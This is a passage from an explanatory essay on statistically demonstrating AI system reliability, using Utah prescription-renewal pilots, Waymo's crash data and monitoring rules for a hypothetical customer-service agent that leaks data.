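| 0.01% | 0.2% | 29 years |

The sample would quickly expose a system that had broken down, but a system with a 1% error rate could produce 30 wrong prescriptions in 15 weeks before anybody saw one. Physicians would review about 1,500 prescriptions in a year. If they found no errors, that would support an upper limit of about 0.2% on the error rate, which is still 20 times the failure rate that a 99.99% claim allows.

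A staged release also needs rules for moving between stages. Another Utah pilot, in which a system from the company Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions, uses numerical thresholds. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that clinicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which allows at most four disagreements, and then with 99% of the next 1,000. The 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate is 3.6% after four disagreements in 250 decisions and 1.7% after ten in 1,000. A system with a true disagreement rate of 2% would pass the first stage about 44% of the time, but the second only about 1% of the time.

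In its application guidance, *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, the Utah Department of Commerce asks companies for a plan to return to an earlier stage if results get worse. Stages can also last longer than planned. Doctronic's pilot was still in its first stage after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated its disagreements with clinicians as at most minor-to-moderate risk. An assessor would also need the number of renewals to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

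### What 271 million driverless miles show

Among AI systems, driverless cars have the fullest public record measured by *exposure*, the amount of use in which a failure could have happened. For cars, the usual measure is miles driven.

In 2016, researchers at RAND, an American research organization, estimated that measuring the death rate of self-driving cars could take 8.8 billion miles of test-driving. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, includes their calculation that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. Americans have roughly 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles, so cars as safe as human drivers would be involved in about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, enough to measure the rate to within about 20%. Showing only that the rate is below the human one would take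 about 275 million miles without a death.

Derek Jones, a software engineer in the same discussion, asked why RAND had assumed only 100 cars. With 100,000 cars driving an hour a day for 250 days a year, the 8.8 billion miles would take 14 years.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

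| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

All three outcomes happen often enough to compare with human drivers, but deaths alone are too rare. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, so up to three of its crashes could have been fatal. At the average American rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Even if Waymo had been involved in none, a fleet no safer than average would have had about a 5% chance of the same result. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) gives a figure of 4 million miles a week. At that rate, Waymo would need about 42 years to drive 8.8 billion miles.

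Results for single cities can look stronger than they are. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about ten over the same distance, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two, and a fleet with the same crash rate as humans would have about a 15% chance of having none.

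The overall figures also combine crash types with very different results. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found that injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark over Waymo's first 56.7 million miles, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The researchers chose outcomes frequent enough to test at that mileage.

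### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo has to report even minor contact, while many human drivers never tell the police about a crash. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the correction, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would fall from 82% to about 74%, so the correction explains only a small part of the gap. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that deploy airbags or cause serious injuries, which probably favors the human drivers.

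Critics also point out that Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to get hurt. thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026) gives Waymo's reply that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that its airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The airbag results support Waymo. If empty seats explained most of the difference in injuries, the difference in airbag crashes should be much smaller, but both are 82%.

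It also matters which crashes are counted. Waymo (2025) stopped displaying its results for all police-reported crashes, citing systematic problems with California's police data, though anyone can still download them. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers.

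An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a smaller advantage than Waymo did. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) indicates that Austin was an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

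The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so none of Waymo's percentages apply to freeway driving. On city streets, the estimated human injury rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, but its results may not hold in a new city.

### What a change does to old evidence

Waymo's software and service areas have changed while it accumulated these miles, so the total doesn't describe any single version. AI services can change even faster. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found that ChatGPT's behavior differed substantially between versions only months apart.

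Changes to the system, its use and the grader each undermine a different part of the evidence. For the customer-service agent, this might mean:

| Change | What the company must measure again | What it may be able to keep |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Leak rates for every kind of request | The usage profile and the checks on the grader |
| New instructions | Leak rates wherever the agent sees them | Leak rates elsewhere |
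| New tool | Leak rates in conversations where the agent can use it | Leak rates where it can't |
| New customers | How common each kind of request is | Leak rates for each kind, if the new customers word their requests similarly |
| New grader | The grader's error rates | The recorded conversations, which the new grader can mark again |

New customers can make a claim false even if the agent doesn't change. If the agent leaks only in conversations about shared accounts, and a new family plan triples the share of such conversations, the leak rate also triples.

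Engineers disagree about how much evidence still counts after a change. Chambers, a systems engineer, argues that changing a single line of code or one parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Chambers's example is an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in July 2019, when one bad firewall rule took down a large part of the web. A small change can clearly have a large effect, and nobody can tell what effect retraining had by inspecting a model's parameters. The company should therefore start collecting evidence again whenever it can't explain why a change wouldn't affect the leak rate, which will usually be the case with a new model.

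Lorenzo Strigini, to whom Chambers was replying, takes a less absolute view. Developers always take precautions that give some confidence in a car's safety before it drives, and a safe driving record adds to that confidence. Strigini and colleagues have extended this reasoning to changes in the car or its use, but the conclusion still depends heavily on the initial confidence.

To apply evidence from an old release to a new one, the company needs an argument that the particular change didn't make failures more common, and any doubt about that argument adds to its doubt about the claim. Suppose the old release passed 46,050 conversations without a leak, which gives 99% confidence in the claim. If the company is 99% sure that an update didn't raise the leak rate, its total doubt is at most 2%. After four such updates the doubt could reach 5%, and the company would need new tests before a fifth.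 If it had run only 29,956 conversations, its doubt would have started at 5%, leaving no room for doubt about even one update.

The company can also retest only what changed. Suppose it rewrites the instructions for refunds, which account for 5% of conversations, and an ordinary program shows them to the agent only after a customer opens the refund form. The 46,050 old conversations show, at 97.5% confidence, that leaks outside refunds occur in at most about 0.8 of every 10,000 conversations overall. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, that leaves 0.2 for refunds, so up to 4 in 10,000 refund conversations may leak. Showing that the refund rate is within this limit, also at 97.5% confidence, would take about 9,300 refund conversations without a leak, instead of the 29,956 conversations in a full test. This wouldn't work if the agent saw the new instructions in every conversation, because they might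 affect its other answers.

### When to withdraw the claim

Zhao recommends lighter monitoring between full tests. The company could have its grader check every conversation and its staff confirm the leaks each day. It then needs a rule for how many leaks are too many.

An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if the company repeats it daily, because every look is another chance of a false alarm. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, avoids this problem. The company compares how well two leak rates explain the results so far: the limit of 1 in 10,000, and twice that. After n conversations with k leaks, the ratio is approximately

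R = 2ᵏ × e^(−n/10,000).

R starts at 1. Each leak doubles it, and each day without a leak divides it by about 2.7. The company withdraws the claim if R reaches 20. If the true leak rate is at or below the limit, the average value of R never rises above 1, so the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the company checks.

This rule is slow to detect a fault that appears after a long period without leaks. After 60 days without a leak, R is so small that a new fault causing ten leaks a day would cause more than 100 before R reached 20. To detect such faults sooner, the company can start a new count every week while keeping the old ones running, and withdraw the claim if any count reaches the threshold. If the agent goes into use in early December and the claim expires on 31 March, there will be 18 counts. Raising the threshold to 360 (18 × 20) keeps the total chance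 of a false alarm at or below 5%.

| Days since a count began | Average leaks at the limit | Withdraw at, with one count | Withdraw at, with 18 weekly counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 13 |
| 7 | 7 | 15 | 19 |
| 14 | 14 | 25 | 29 |
| 30 | 30 | 48 | 52 |

With weekly counts, the company would usually detect a fault that causes ten leaks a day within about two days. If the leak rate were double the limit from the start, the company would take about 16 days on average to detect it. If the company relied on complaints instead, and customers complained about one leak in ten, detecting that same rate would take about 160 days, which is longer than the claim lasts.

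An agent that leaks only slightly more often than the limit may never trigger this rule. The company therefore also needs to *suspend* the claim when the evidence for it becomes too weak, even if the evidence doesn't yet show that the claim is false. It can use the same kind of ratio to compare the limit with the leak rate it hopes for, say 1 in 100,000. To keep 95% confidence while checking as often as it likes, the company then needs about

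33,300 + 25,600 × k

conversations with k leaks, counting both tests and real use of the same release. Suppose it tests 33,300 conversations without a leak, releases the agent, and sees a leak in the first hour. It should stop making the claim until it has about 25,600 conversations since release with no further leak, which takes two and a half days. An agent that leaks once in 100,000 conversations will easily earn the claim back. One that leaks once in 10,000 will fall further behind with every leak.

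More serious leaks need stricter rules. A single leak of many customers' records at once should be enough to withdraw the claim that the agent meets the company's limit for such leaks, which was 1 in 100 million conversations. The agent will have handled about 1.2 million conversations by the end of March, so if it met that limit, there would be only about a 1% chance of even one such leak by then.
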